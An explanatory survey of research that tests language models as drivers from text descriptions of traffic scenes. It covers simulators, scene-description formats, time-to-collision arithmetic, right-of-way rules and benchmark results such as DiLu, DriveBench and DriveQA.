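# Language Models as Drivers: Tests on Traffic Scenes Described in Text

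## What does it mean for a language model to drive from text?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. General-purpose language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether these models can also drive. They describe the traffic around a simulated car in words and numbers, ask the model what the car should do, and run the answer in a simulator. In the basic version, the model receives a few lines of text about its own car and the cars nearby, but no camera image. It outputs an action, such as slowing down or moving to the left lane, and does not control the steering directly.

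Researchers use the term "ego vehicle" for the car that the model controls, to distinguish it from other road users. A language-model agent is a model that repeatedly receives a description of a situation, chooses an action and receives the outcome. Most agents in these tests run on models that companies built for general use rather than for traffic. Driverless taxis on public roads are designed differently.

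### The test loop

The simulator keeps the position and speed of every vehicle as numbers. A short program turns those numbers into a scene description, the text that the model receives about its own car, the road and the other road users. The model replies with a driving command chosen from a short list. A low-level controller, ordinary software with no language model, turns the command into steering, throttle and braking. The simulator then works out where every vehicle is a moment later, and the cycle repeats.

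Many of these tests use highway-env, a free simulator in which the agent chooses among five commands: faster, slower, keep going, change lane left and change lane right. According to the Farama Foundation's *Actions*, a page of the simulator's documentation, a command only sets a new target speed or lane, and controllers steer and accelerate until the car reaches it. If the agent picks a command that isn't possible, such as a left change from the leftmost lane, the car keeps going. At the simulator's intersection, the agent has fewer commands by default, because software steers the car along its path and the agent controls only the speed.

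The model therefore does less than the word "driving" suggests, since it never has to hold a lane or judge how hard to press a pedal. Some researchers give the model more to do. In *AnchorDrive*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write out accelerations moment by moment for two cars at once, while a second model checked each plan and sent back the bad ones. They did this to stage collisions on request for testing other driving systems.

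### One decision in numbers

The time to collision is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 40 metres behind a car in the same lane that is travelling at 12 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 8 metres every second, so if both cars hold their speed, the ego vehicle will reach the other car in 40 ÷ 8 = 5 seconds.

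The program describes the scene in text: the model's car is travelling at 20 m/s, the car ahead is 40 m away and travelling at 12 m/s, and the neighbouring lanes are occupied. The model answers "slower". If that command takes 2 m/s off the car's speed over the next second, then in the next description the car is travelling at 18 m/s, the gap is 33 m and the time to collision has risen to 5.5 seconds. A different answer would have produced a different description, and the difference grows when the model repeats its choice.

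| Command, given twice | Gap after 1 s | Time to collision after 1 s | Gap after 2 s | Time to collision after 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 33 m | 5.5 s | 28 m | 7.0 s |
| Keep going | 32 m | 4.0 s | 24 m | 3.0 s |
| Faster | 31 m | 3.1 s | 20 m | 1.7 s |

If the car ahead instead stops instantly at the start, the 40-metre gap closes at the full 20 m/s, and the time to collision drops from 5 seconds to 2. Hard braking at 6 m/s² would stop the ego vehicle in about 33 metres, just short of the stopped car. With the gentle "slower" of this example, it would hit that car at more than 15 m/s. A model can therefore choose the right word from the menu and still crash, depending on how the low-level controller carries out the command and how soon it takes effect.

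Time to collision also fails to capture some dangers because it assumes that nobody changes speed. If two cars are travelling five metres apart at the same speed, the gap is not closing, so time to collision has no value. Yet the rear driver would have almost no room to stop if the front one braked.

Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, built one of the simplest versions of the loop around time to collision. Their scene description contained four numbers: the ego vehicle's speed and the time to collision in the left, current and right lanes. The instructions defined a time to collision below 2 seconds as dangerous and allowed the model to speed up only if the current lane was clearly safe, above 3 seconds. They also set a target speed of around 30 m/s where that was safe. The model had to reply with a single digit from 0 to 4.

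In the invented scene, those thresholds permit "faster" at 5 seconds and again at 3.1 seconds. One second later, the figure is 1.7 seconds. Each choice obeyed the thresholds, but the two in sequence put the car in danger.

The two models that Anvar and colleagues tested in this way, both small enough to run on a single graphics card, erred in the opposite direction. One of them, Google's Gemma3-12B, had success rates (the share of simulated drives that end without a collision) of 91% and 94% on two versions of the simulated highway. It never changed lanes, and its average speed was below 21 m/s. Driving at the lowest speed the simulator allowed kept the car away from other traffic, so a high success rate alone does not show that a model drives skillfully.

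### Closed-loop tests and question tests

The experiments so far are closed-loop tests, in which each action changes the traffic situation that the model faces next. In a question test, the model answers questions about a situation that its answers do not change.

*Drive Like a Human* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early question test that used two photographs of a pickup truck with traffic cones in its bed. In one photograph, more cones lay scattered on the ground. A separate image model turned each photograph into a written description, and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, had to decide what a car following the truck should do. When all the cones were in the truck, GPT-3.5 identified no hazard and advised against slowing down, since trucks often carry cargo. When there were cones on the ground, it advised the driver to slow down and keep a distance. Both answers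 are sensible, but the test involved no driving, so it didn't show whether the model would have braked early enough or what it would have done a second later.

Developers of driverless cars similarly distinguish between replaying recorded traffic and simulating traffic that responds. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replay to stepping into a video, where the surrounding cars move but don't react to the newcomer. In a closed-loop simulation, the other cars react to a swerve or a hard stop, and the tester can see what happens next.

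Question tests are still useful because they are quick and can cover odd situations that no simulator contains. They measure whether a model can name a good action, while a closed-loop test also measures whether its actions work together in sequence and whether it can recover from a poor one.

### What the simulators contain

highway-env is the simplest of the three simulators that matter most here. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists ten situations, among them a multilane highway, a merge from an on-ramp, a roundabout, an intersection without traffic lights and overtaking on a two-way road. The default highway has four lanes, 50 other vehicles and a length of 40 seconds, and it rewards speed as well as the avoidance of collisions.

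CARLA is a three-dimensional city simulator. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) started with two small towns, with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road, and added cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and 18 combinations of light and weather. Pedestrians may cross the road at any point. The researchers said they used simulation partly because some scenes, such as a child running out in front of a car, are too dangerous to stage. CARLA can render camera images, but it also supplies the exact position and outline of every moving object, which a program can use directly to write scene descriptions.

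nuPlan starts from real traffic. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, recorded 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, leaving out night and heavy rain. A simulation begins from a recorded moment. It can then either replay the recording or let the ego vehicle depart from it. In the most responsive setting the other cars follow a standard formula that keeps them a reasonable distance behind whatever is in front of them. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too hard to model. A simulated pedestrian in nuPlan will therefore walk on as recorded even if the ego vehicle has taken a different course and is now in the way.

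### Why researchers use text

A car may hit a pedestrian because it failed to detect the pedestrian, or because it detected the pedestrian and chose the wrong action. When the scene is described in text, using correct positions and speeds from the simulator, a camera or image-recognition program cannot have caused the crash, so researchers can look for the cause in the decision, the controller or the description itself. However, the result assumes perfect perception, which no real car has.

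Testing with text is also cheap. A researcher can write instructions for an existing model and start testing without a fleet of cars or a training run. Anvar and colleagues chose small models partly because a typical university laboratory can afford to run them.

A language model can also state a reason for each action. Researchers often ask it to reason step by step before answering, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Karim, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement*, count it as an advantage that people can inspect these steps. A steering network that outputs only an angle provides no such steps. However, the stated reason is also generated text, and it may not match the process that produced the command. Tests that ask for only a digit don't elicit a stated reason.

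Karim and colleagues also describe a "modality gap" between the prose that language models mainly learn from and the positions, speeds and physical forces that make up traffic. Putting the numbers into sentences gets them into the model but does not ensure that it can calculate with them.

### How driverless taxis differ

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, drives its cars with several networks rather than giving a chatbot a written description and waiting for a command. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the design. One network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) for fast reactions. A vision-language model, a relative of the language model that also takes in images, runs alongside it. Waymo trained this model with the help of Google's Gemini and then tuned it on its own driving data. A third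 network uses the output of both to plan the car's path, and a separate safety layer checks that path.

The vision-language model is meant for unusual scenes, such as Waymo's example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Even if the lanes around the vehicle are physically clear, the model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. In its 2026 account, Waymo says such models are "too slow for real-time control" and, without help, judge positions and distances too poorly to drive.

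Waymo has a commercial interest in that verdict, because several rivals are developing simpler designs. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building single networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the two companies' systems differ less than their marketing implies. Whichever account is right, these systems work from sensors and learn from driving data, unlike the general models in the text tests.

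Some Waymo cars now have a Gemini assistant that passengers can talk to, which could be mistaken for a language model that drives the car. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* that the assistant can change the music or the cabin temperature but has no control over the car's movement or route and no access to live driving data.

### The hope, and the first experiments

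Rare cases like the burning vehicle first drew researchers to language models. A driving system that learns from recorded traffic sees many examples of following a lane but very few of a truck about to lose its load. In July 2023, Fu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory argued that collecting more data would never close this gap, because there is always another rare case. People handle such cases with common sense. A general language model might also handle them, even without a training example of the particular scene, because it has learned from a great deal of text about trucks, cargo and cones.

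Fu and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in which GPT-3.5 drove in highway-env and could call small programs for information. In one scene, the ego vehicle was in the rightmost lane behind a slower car. GPT-3.5 retrieved the list of available commands and used the programs to check them one at a time. The checks showed a possible collision if the ego vehicle accelerated and no danger if it held its speed or moved left. GPT-3.5 moved left, and its stated reason was that the other lane offered more flexibility. They reported a pass rate of over 60% without any driving-specific training.

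In September 2023, an overlapping team introduced *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023), a fuller system that gives the model a memory of past drives. Each entry pairs a scene description with the reasoning that led to a good decision. When a new scene arrives, the software finds the entries for the most similar past scenes and gives them to the model as worked examples. The researchers wrote the first five entries by hand.

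DiLu adds further entries to its memory by reflection. After a drive without a collision, the software stores several of its decisions as examples. After a crash, it sends the faulty decision and the reasoning behind it to GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, with instructions to find the mistake, correct it and propose a way to avoid it. The software then stores the corrected version in the memory. GPT-3.5, which does the driving, does not change, so all of the learning comes from changes to the text it receives.

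The test was a 30-second drive on a four-lane motorway in fairly dense traffic, with one decision per simulated second. GPT-3.5 completed no drives without the memory, and its median run lasted fewer than five decisions. With 40 stored experiences and five examples shown at each decision, it completed almost every drive.

Wen and colleagues also compared DiLu with GRAD, a system that had learned to drive by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). On the four-lane road, DiLu reached a success rate of 70% with its 40 memories, and GRAD reached 69% after 600,000 practice drives. They then tested both on a five-lane road with denser traffic, which neither had prepared for. DiLu's success rate fell to 35%, and GRAD's performance dropped by 85%.

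It is striking that forty written examples matched 600,000 practice drives, and the smaller loss on the new road fits the idea that advice in plain language carries over better than habits fitted to one setting. But each setting had only ten test scenarios, too few for the one-point lead to mean anything. A 35% success rate also means that about two drives in three ended in a collision within half a minute. DiLu needed 5 to 10 seconds for each decision, which did no harm only because the simulation paused in the meantime.

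Neither paper ran a proper closed-loop test of whether language models can handle rare situations, which was the original hope. The simulated motorway has lanes and cars but no loose cargo, cones or fires, so the driving scores cover only ordinary traffic. The evidence on rare situations came from a few hand-picked question tests.

The two papers also report different results for GPT-3.5 driving without a stock of examples in the same simulator. It passed over 60% of drives in the July paper and none in the September paper. Part of the gap is probably due to the information the model received. In the July paper, helper programs checked each possible action and warned of collisions. In the September paper, the scene description gave only positions, speeds and accelerations, so GPT-3.5 had to work out the danger itself. Traffic density may also account for some of the gap.

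## What does the text tell the model, and does it notice the road users that matter?

If GPT-3.5's two scores differed partly because of the information it received, the scene description is part of the experiment. The program that writes the description determines which road users appear, how precisely they are described and how much of the calculation is done before the model starts.

### One junction in four formats

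Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a crossroads without traffic lights, where it will go straight on. A cyclist is riding ahead of it in the same lane. A car is coming from the right, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb just before the junction.

The shortest format gives only times to collision, as in the prompt that Anvar and colleagues used for highway driving:

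> Your speed: 10 m/s. Time to collision: left lane, none; current lane, 3.0 s; right lane, none.

The 3.0 seconds refer to the cyclist, who is 15 metres ahead and travelling at 5 m/s. The crossing car does not appear because it isn't in any of the three lanes. The pedestrian does not appear either. These omissions matter little on a highway, where everyone travels in parallel lanes, but at a junction the format leaves out the fastest vehicle on a conflicting path.

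A list of road users with positions and speeds restores the other two:

> You: 10 m/s, going straight on.
> Cyclist: 15 m ahead, 1 m to the right, moving in your direction at 5 m/s.
> Car: 32 m ahead, 36 m to the right, moving left at 12 m/s.
> Pedestrian: 24 m ahead, 4 m to the right, standing still.

*SanDRA* (2025), which pairs a language model with a mathematical safety check, fills in a template of this kind. On motorways, the entry for each car lists its ID number, its lane relative to the ego vehicle, its direction of travel and its distance ahead or behind. The software adds measures of danger such as time to collision.

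The list is still a snapshot. A third format adds recent history, here the distance of each road user to the right of the ego vehicle's path:

> Car: 50 m one second ago, 42.5 m half a second ago, 36 m now.
> Cyclist: 1.4 m, 1.2 m, 1 m.
> Pedestrian: 5 m, 4.3 m, 4 m.

The car covered 7.5 metres in the first half-second and 6.5 metres in the next, so it is braking at about 4 m/s². At that rate it will stop 18 metres short of the ego vehicle's path. The history therefore suggests that the driver is giving way, whereas in the snapshot the car seems to be heading for a collision. The history also shows the cyclist drifting towards the middle of the lane and the pedestrian walking up to the kerb and stopping. Some snapshot lists, including DiLu's, give each vehicle's acceleration, which would also reveal the braking.

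The histories in *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) had four frames, half a second apart, and covered the ego vehicle and up to eight of the nearest vehicles within 100 metres.

The last format is a prose account:

> You are approaching a crossroads in town. A cyclist is riding just ahead of you. A car coming from the right seems to be slowing down, and a pedestrian has stopped at the kerb and may be about to cross.

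A prose description can include an impression, such as "may be about to cross", that a list of numbers has no column for. However, this version gives no distances, so the model cannot calculate whether the car could stop in time. Its writer has also done part of the model's task by choosing which road users to mention.

*Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (2025) reports a test in which eight models read captions of 1,000 risky driving events and recommended an evasive manoeuvre for each. The best, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with the human drivers in 93.7% of cases. But a caption of a near miss is likely to name the road user who caused it and little else, so the model has to choose a response to a hazard that someone has already picked out.

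| | Time-to-collision figures | List | List with history | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing car | Missing | Position and speed | Position, speed and braking | Direction and an impression of its speed |
| Pedestrian's hesitation | Missing | Missing | Partly, from the last steps | If the writer noticed it |
| Where the pedestrian is looking | Missing | Missing | Missing | If the writer noticed it |
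| Pedestrian hidden behind a van | Missing | Depends on the program | Depends on the program | If the writer knows |
| Bends, kerbs and crossings | Missing | Only if added | Only if added | Roughly |

Hidden pedestrians are a problem for any program that lists the road users in a scene, because the simulator records everyone's position. If the program lists everyone, the model is told about people no driver could see. If it leaves out hidden people, the description gives no sign of a blind spot unless it also mentions the parked van that creates it. A fair test should therefore mention the van but not the pedestrian behind it.

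The shape of the road matters because a vehicle's position and speed aren't enough to predict where it will go on a bend. Qu and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the next two seconds at a simulated roundabout. Extending each vehicle's current motion in a straight line missed 29% of the dangerous actions and gave false alarms for 13% of the safe ones. A model that had learned how vehicles move in these scenes missed 7.5% and gave false alarms for 1.1%.

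### Finding the conflict in the numbers

A scene description already contains the word "cyclist", so the model doesn't have to find one among the pixels as a camera system does. The model still has to work out which of the listed road users will be in the same place as the ego vehicle at the same time.

For the crossing car in the snapshot, the two paths meet 32 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, which will get there in 32 ÷ 10 = 3.2 seconds. The car has 36 metres to go at 12 m/s and will get there in 3.0 seconds. If it is 4.5 metres long, it needs almost 0.4 seconds to clear the spot, so it will still be there when the ego vehicle arrives. The usual time-to-collision formula doesn't apply here, because it is meant for one vehicle following another. The pedestrian's speed is zero, so by the same calculation the pedestrian never reaches the ego vehicle's path, and only general knowledge about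 people at kerbs suggests any danger.

The arithmetic gets longer if the description uses fixed map coordinates. The ego vehicle might be at (512, 230) and the car at (548, 262). The model must subtract the first position from the second to find that the car is 36 metres to the right and 32 metres ahead. If the ego vehicle isn't facing along one of the map's axes, the model must also rotate the result. It has to repeat this for every road user.

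*Risk-Aware Driving Scenario Analysis with Large Language Models* (Gao, Piccinini and Betz, 2025), later expanded and retitled *From Words to Collisions*, tested how much this difference matters. It used scenes from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic situations for testing route-planning software. One description gave every vehicle's position, orientation, speed, acceleration and lane in fixed coordinates. Another took the ego vehicle's viewpoint, giving distances ahead and to the side, a label such as "front-left", and a phrase such as "Obstacle is driving toward the ego car laterally from the left".

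In the first version of the paper, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read 100 scenes that ended in a collision and had to name the vehicle that the ego vehicle collided with. When the text gave positions in fixed coordinates, every model was right less than 25% of the time. Accuracy rose to around 75% when the text described the scene from the ego vehicle's viewpoint, and passed 90% when it also gave the distance and time to collision for each vehicle.

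The expanded version added about 100 harmless scenes, which made it possible to detect false alarms. The models had to decide whether a scene contained a collision, with all the aids the researchers tried: background information, instructions to reason step by step, and worked examples.

| Model | Collisions detected, fixed coordinates | False alarms, fixed coordinates | Collisions detected, ego viewpoint | False alarms, ego viewpoint |
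|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 100 | 0 of 104 | 95 of 100 | 20 of 104 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 of 100 | 2 of 104 | 97 of 100 | 19 of 104 |

With fixed coordinates, the models classified almost every scene as safe. From the ego vehicle's viewpoint, they detected nearly every collision but also gave false alarms in about a fifth of the harmless scenes. The aids account for part of the increase in both detections and false alarms. Without them, Gemini detected 54 of the 100 collisions from the ego viewpoint and gave no false alarms.

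Half of these scenes led to a collision, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. If one scene in 1,000 led to a collision, a false-alarm rate of 20% would produce about 200 false alarms for every collision. A car that braked at each false alarm would be a hazard to the vehicles behind it.

In another test, Gao and colleagues gave the models one second of history for the vehicles within 30 metres and asked them to predict whether the scene would soon become dangerous. From the ego viewpoint, the three models detected between 84 and 89 of 100 dangerous scenes, with 16 to 24 false alarms in 100 safe ones. With fixed coordinates they detected between 22 and 45 dangerous scenes, which is poor but better than in the collision test, perhaps because there were fewer vehicles to compare.

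For the ego viewpoint, the software had already done the subtraction and rotation, and its phrases nearly stated the conflict outright, so the large gains do not mean that the models had become better at geometry. *SpatialText* (2026), a text-only test unrelated to driving, points to the same weakness. Models did well with compass directions but poorly when they had to work out left and right from someone's viewpoint. Similarly, *ItinBench* (2026) found that telling models to shorten a planned route did not help until the prompt stated in words which places were close together. The excess distance then fell from about 25% to 15%.

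### From coordinates to commands, 2023 to 2026

Detecting a conflict is useful only if the model then chooses the right command. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Decision Making in Autonomous Driving* (Tanahashi, Inoue and colleagues, 2023), an early study from the Japanese self-driving car company Turing, used questions to test both steps together. Each question described a two-lane road, the ego vehicle's lane and speed, and the type, position and speed of the vehicles around it. The model chose from five actions equivalent to the commands in highway-env.

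On 34 questions that depended only on positions and speeds, Meta's LLaMA-2 7B chose correctly 12 times, GPT-3.5 18 times and GPT-4 21 times. Random guessing would have got about seven right. Asking GPT-4 for a reason made almost no difference on these questions, but it raised accuracy from 46% to 64% on 50 harder questions that combined positions with traffic rules.

In one example, the ego vehicle was travelling at 100 km/h where the limit was 70, and the user had asked it to follow a vehicle 50 metres ahead that was moving at 50 km/h. At those speeds the gap would close in 3.6 seconds. GPT-4 chose to decelerate, but LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 chose to maintain speed, with LLaMA-2 explaining that this would avoid a collision. The samples are small and all three models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The example is still instructive because LLaMA-2 repeated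 both speeds correctly in its explanation but failed to infer that the gap was closing.

Qu and colleagues ran a much larger closed-loop comparison in November 2026. Their driver was Jev, a decision model released that September by TypeSafe AI. Jev reads text and outputs only a probability for each option on a fixed menu. It drove simulated motorway merges once with an ordinary scene description and once with a description of consequences. For the latter, software predicted the next two seconds under each available command, then stated whether the car would collide, its minimum time to collision, and its final lane and speed.

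Jev collided in 26.0% of 500 trials when given the ordinary description and in 2.4% when given the predicted consequences. Each trial was one car in one simulated run. The scenes and the model were the same, so the difference came from the text. The collision rate was 2.8% when the software simply assumed that the other drivers would hold their speed and heading, so the prediction did not need to be sophisticated.

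Both cars in each merge were automated, and the two texts also differed in that only the one describing consequences took account of the other car's speed setting. But Qu and colleagues repeated the comparison on recorded traffic from two Californian freeways, with a single automated car, and found an even larger drop, from 48.2% to 2.8%.

A model that avoids collisions in this way is hardly noticing other road users, because the software has already detected them. The software marks an action as dangerous if the time to collision would fall below 1.5 seconds, and Jev is instructed not to pick such an action when a safe one exists. Jev complied in 98.7% of the merge decisions where it had a safe option. The model only has to choose among the safe actions according to the passenger's wishes. GPT-4o-mini, shown the same consequences, collided in only 2.2% of trials but mostly ignored requests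 to stop.

The two-second horizon is also a limit. In the junction snapshot, the crossing car is three seconds from the ego vehicle's path, so a warning would appear only about a second later.

The low scores on coordinates in these tests come from older models and from Jev, which doesn't reason step by step. They are weak evidence about what a current reasoning model could work out for itself, especially if it had time to calculate. Qu and colleagues also tested GPT-6-luna, a recent OpenAI reasoning model, which had the lowest collision rate of all at 0.6%. But they gave it the consequences and never tested it on the ordinary description.

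### Plausible answers without looking

A model can also get an answer right without using the scene. It can say that a car is going straight ahead, since most cars are, or advise the driver to slow down and keep their distance, which is rarely bad advice. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, checked for this with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about driving images. They asked 12 vision-language models the questions, then replaced the images with black ones and asked again.

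One kind of question gave an object's position in a camera image and asked whether the object was going ahead, turning left or turning right. GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with the images and 59.5% without them. The scores of two smaller models, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2-VL 7B, also changed by no more than three points when the images were removed. People who could see the images scored 93.3%.

These models scored above the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. Xie and colleagues traced part of this advantage to the questions, which stated the camera and the object's coordinates. An object near the centre of the front camera's image, for example, is probably a car driving ahead. A tendency to repeat one answer may explain much of the rest. LLaVA-1.5 consistently answered "going ahead" and its 13B version scored 50%, which implies that this was the correct answer to about half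 the questions. GPT-4o therefore scored only nine points higher than a program that always answers "going ahead" would.

The problem was worse in the data from which Xie and colleagues built DriveBench. "Going ahead" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the ego vehicle's next movement before they rebalanced the set. On the rebalanced questions, which had four options, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with images and 24.0% without, both close to the 25% expected from guessing.

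The problem was harder to see on open questions, such as what the ego vehicle should do next. GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on them when it had no images. GPT-3.5 marked the answers and gave credit for coherent, sensible explanations whether or not they matched what was on the road.

Not every model behaved like this. The larger Qwen2-VL 72B fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on the moving-object questions without the images. Newer tests also gave mixed results. In *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), three stronger models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, lost 11 to 17 points without the image, while the older LLaVA-1.6-7B hardly changed. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six small open models with yes-or-no questions about bad weather and junctions. The models still made confident driving decisions when the image was blank. They answered reworded questions consistently,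 but did little better than chance when a question contained a "not".

How a model handles missing information seems to depend on which answers it is allowed to give. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested Google's Gemma-4-12B with the option of declining to answer. Without images, it declined on 2,884 of 2,991 questions that the images would have settled. The usual set of driving commands has no such option, so an agent whose scene description lacks the crucial fact must still pick a command. That command will look as definite as one based on a complete description.

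These tests used image models, but an agent that reads text can guess from typical traffic at least as easily. In the junction scene, "slower" is a good answer, and a model that always slows down will give it without using the entry for the crossing car. Researchers can check whether a model uses that entry by deleting it, or by moving the car to the far side of the junction and pointing it away, and then running the scene again. If the command never changes, the car is not affecting the model's choice.

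### Does a perfect list make the test too easy?

Text tests assume perfect perception, so an obvious objection is that they spare the model the hardest part of driving, detecting what is in the scene. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) makes this point about image models that receive extra information about the objects in a scene, since on the road the agent must detect those objects itself. Qu and colleagues list the use of true positions instead of perception as a limitation of their study.

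Software may also select which road users the model is told about. In the recorded freeway traffic, typically 67 vehicles were within 100 metres of the car, but the prediction model tracked only eight. Software chose those eight, taking vehicles from the car's own lane and the adjacent lanes first. This is sensible on a freeway, but at a crossroads the same rule could leave out a car coming from the right, and the model would then have no information about it.

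Defenders of text tests can reply that removing perception isolates the decision. When GPT-4o is given the exact position of every vehicle and detects one collision in 100, camera errors can't explain the misses. The comparison of Jev's two descriptions would also have been much harder to interpret if the positions had contained errors that varied from run to run.

The reply is convincing when a model fails, because an agent that cannot find the conflict in a perfect list is unlikely to find it in an imperfect one. It is less convincing when a model succeeds, because the software that wrote the description may account for most of a good score. Jev's 26.0% collision rate is better evidence of how well the model itself understands traffic than its 2.4% rate, although the system with the lower rate is safer. A test of whether a model notices other road users must give it their positions and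 speeds and leave it to work out who is about to collide.

The same objection can apply to tests in a real car. Tanahashi and colleagues let GPT-4 direct a car on private ground, where a driver could tell it to head for one of three coloured cones. A camera system located the cones and listed them. When a traffic officer signalled the car to stop, a separate recognition program, not GPT-4, detected the signal and added a "stop" rule to the prompt, which GPT-4 then followed.

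## Do models know the rules at stop signs and junctions, and can they do the arithmetic?

In Turing's test car, software added the relevant rule to GPT-4's prompt. An agent at an ordinary junction usually has no such software, so it has to know which rule applies and work out what the rule requires of each road user. Often it must also calculate whether there is enough time or distance. Researchers have tested these abilities with questions, many of them taken from driving licence exams.

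### The all-way stop

Many junctions in the United States have a stop sign on every approach. Every driver must stop, and the first to arrive has the right of way, meaning they may go first. If two arrive together, the driver on the left gives way to the one on the right.

Suppose three cars reach such a junction, all going straight on. Car A arrives from the south. Two seconds later, car B arrives from the east and car C from the north at the same moment. Car A goes first because it arrived first. Car B is facing west, so car C, to the north, is on its right. Car C therefore goes second and car B third.

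If all three had arrived together, the order would be C, B, A, because C has no car on its right, B has C on its right, and A has B on its right.

Suppose car D arrives from the west at the same moment as the other three. Car C has D on its right, and D has A on its right, so every driver has to wait for another and the rule doesn't determine who goes first. People settle such a tie by making eye contact, waving or edging forward. A list of positions and speeds can show only the last of these.

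The right-hand rule also doesn't help when two cars face each other, since neither is on the other's right. If both are going straight, they can go at the same time. If one is turning left across the other's path, the turning car gives way.

"Right" may be the hardest word in the rule for a language model, because it means a different compass direction for each driver, and SpatialText found that models were weak at this change of viewpoint. The word "together" is vague. If a scene description gives arrival times of 4.0 and 4.3 seconds, the model has to decide whether the drivers arrived together.

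### Questions from American handbooks

Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, built a question set called DriveQA from the official driver's handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, DC. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions from the handbooks, each with an explanation of the correct answer. People then checked the questions against the handbooks and removed those that were ambiguous or inconsistent, which left about 26,000 text questions. They fall into 19 types, including right of way, signs, parking, speed limits, skids and drink-driving law. One question is when a driver may pass another vehicle on the right, and the correct answer is when that vehicle is turning left and there is a clear lane.

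The researchers tested models from 2024 with different amounts of help. Some prompts contained only the question, while others also included relevant handbook passages, retrieved by software, and an instruction to reason step by step. The researchers also fine-tuned the smaller models, training them further on DriveQA questions.

| Model and help | Right of way and lane choice | Speed and distance limits | All 19 types |
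|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, question only | 48.2% | 53.7% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, passages and reasoning | 68.6% | 55.4% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the same after fine-tuning | 91.6% | 72.7% | 87.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B, question only | 58.4% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B, passages and reasoning | 77.9% | 64.9% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B, the same after fine-tuning | 91.2% | 72.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o, passages and reasoning | 97.3% | 76.7% | 92.0% |

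GPT-4o missed fewer than 3% of the right-of-way questions but almost a quarter of those about legal limits. Wei and colleagues attribute the errors on limits to weak numerical reasoning. That may be part of the cause, but a legal limit is mostly a figure to look up, and the figures can differ between states. A model could miss the question without any arithmetic error, because it recalled another state's limit or because the software fetched the wrong passage.

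Fine-tuning brought two small models to over 90% accuracy on right of way, so a model doesn't need to be large to learn these rules. Fine-tuning also raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 64% to 83%, but its explanations then shared less wording with the reference explanations. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model had adapted too closely to the training examples.

DriveQA also has picture questions, which the researchers made in the CARLA simulator by placing cars of different colours around a junction. In one example from the published version, three cars reach a junction without signs or lights at the same time. The yellow car will turn left, and the red and blue cars will go straight. The blue car has right of way because it is on the red car's right and because a car turning left gives way to one going straight.

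GPT-4o scored between 51% and 60% on such questions, depending on the shape of the junction and the camera position. Guessing would have scored 25%. It did somewhat better when the camera looked down from above, so it probably had some trouble working out the layout from the driver's seat. But it still got about four in ten questions wrong from above, even though it recognised about 94% of traffic signs in pictures.

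To answer a picture question, the model must apply a rule to particular cars as well as interpret the picture, whereas it can answer some text questions just by recalling the rule. GPT-4o's 97% on the text questions therefore shows that it knew the handbooks' rules for junctions, but is weaker evidence that it could have put cars A, B and C in the right order.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether training on DriveQA's questions helped with driving tasks. They had two fine-tuned models predict a car's path over three seconds in recorded traffic. The average error fell from 3.06 to 2.71 metres for one model and from 2.98 to 2.91 metres for the other. Training on DriveQA alone made a model worse at naming suitable actions for a scene, but DriveQA helped when the model also trained on examples of that task.

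### The British theory test

The UK theory test has two parts. In the first, learners answer 50 multiple-choice questions and must get 43 (86%) right to pass. In the second, called hazard perception, they watch 14 one-minute clips filmed from a driver's viewpoint and click when they see a hazard developing. The sooner they click after the hazard starts to develop, the more points they get, up to five per hazard. Car drivers need 44 of the 75 points to pass.

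In *Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models*, Pei, Wu and colleagues gave language models a version of each part of the theory test. They collected 726 practice questions for learner drivers (617 text-only and 109 with a picture) and 54 hazard clips from official material. The models, all from early 2025 or before, had to answer each question with a single letter.

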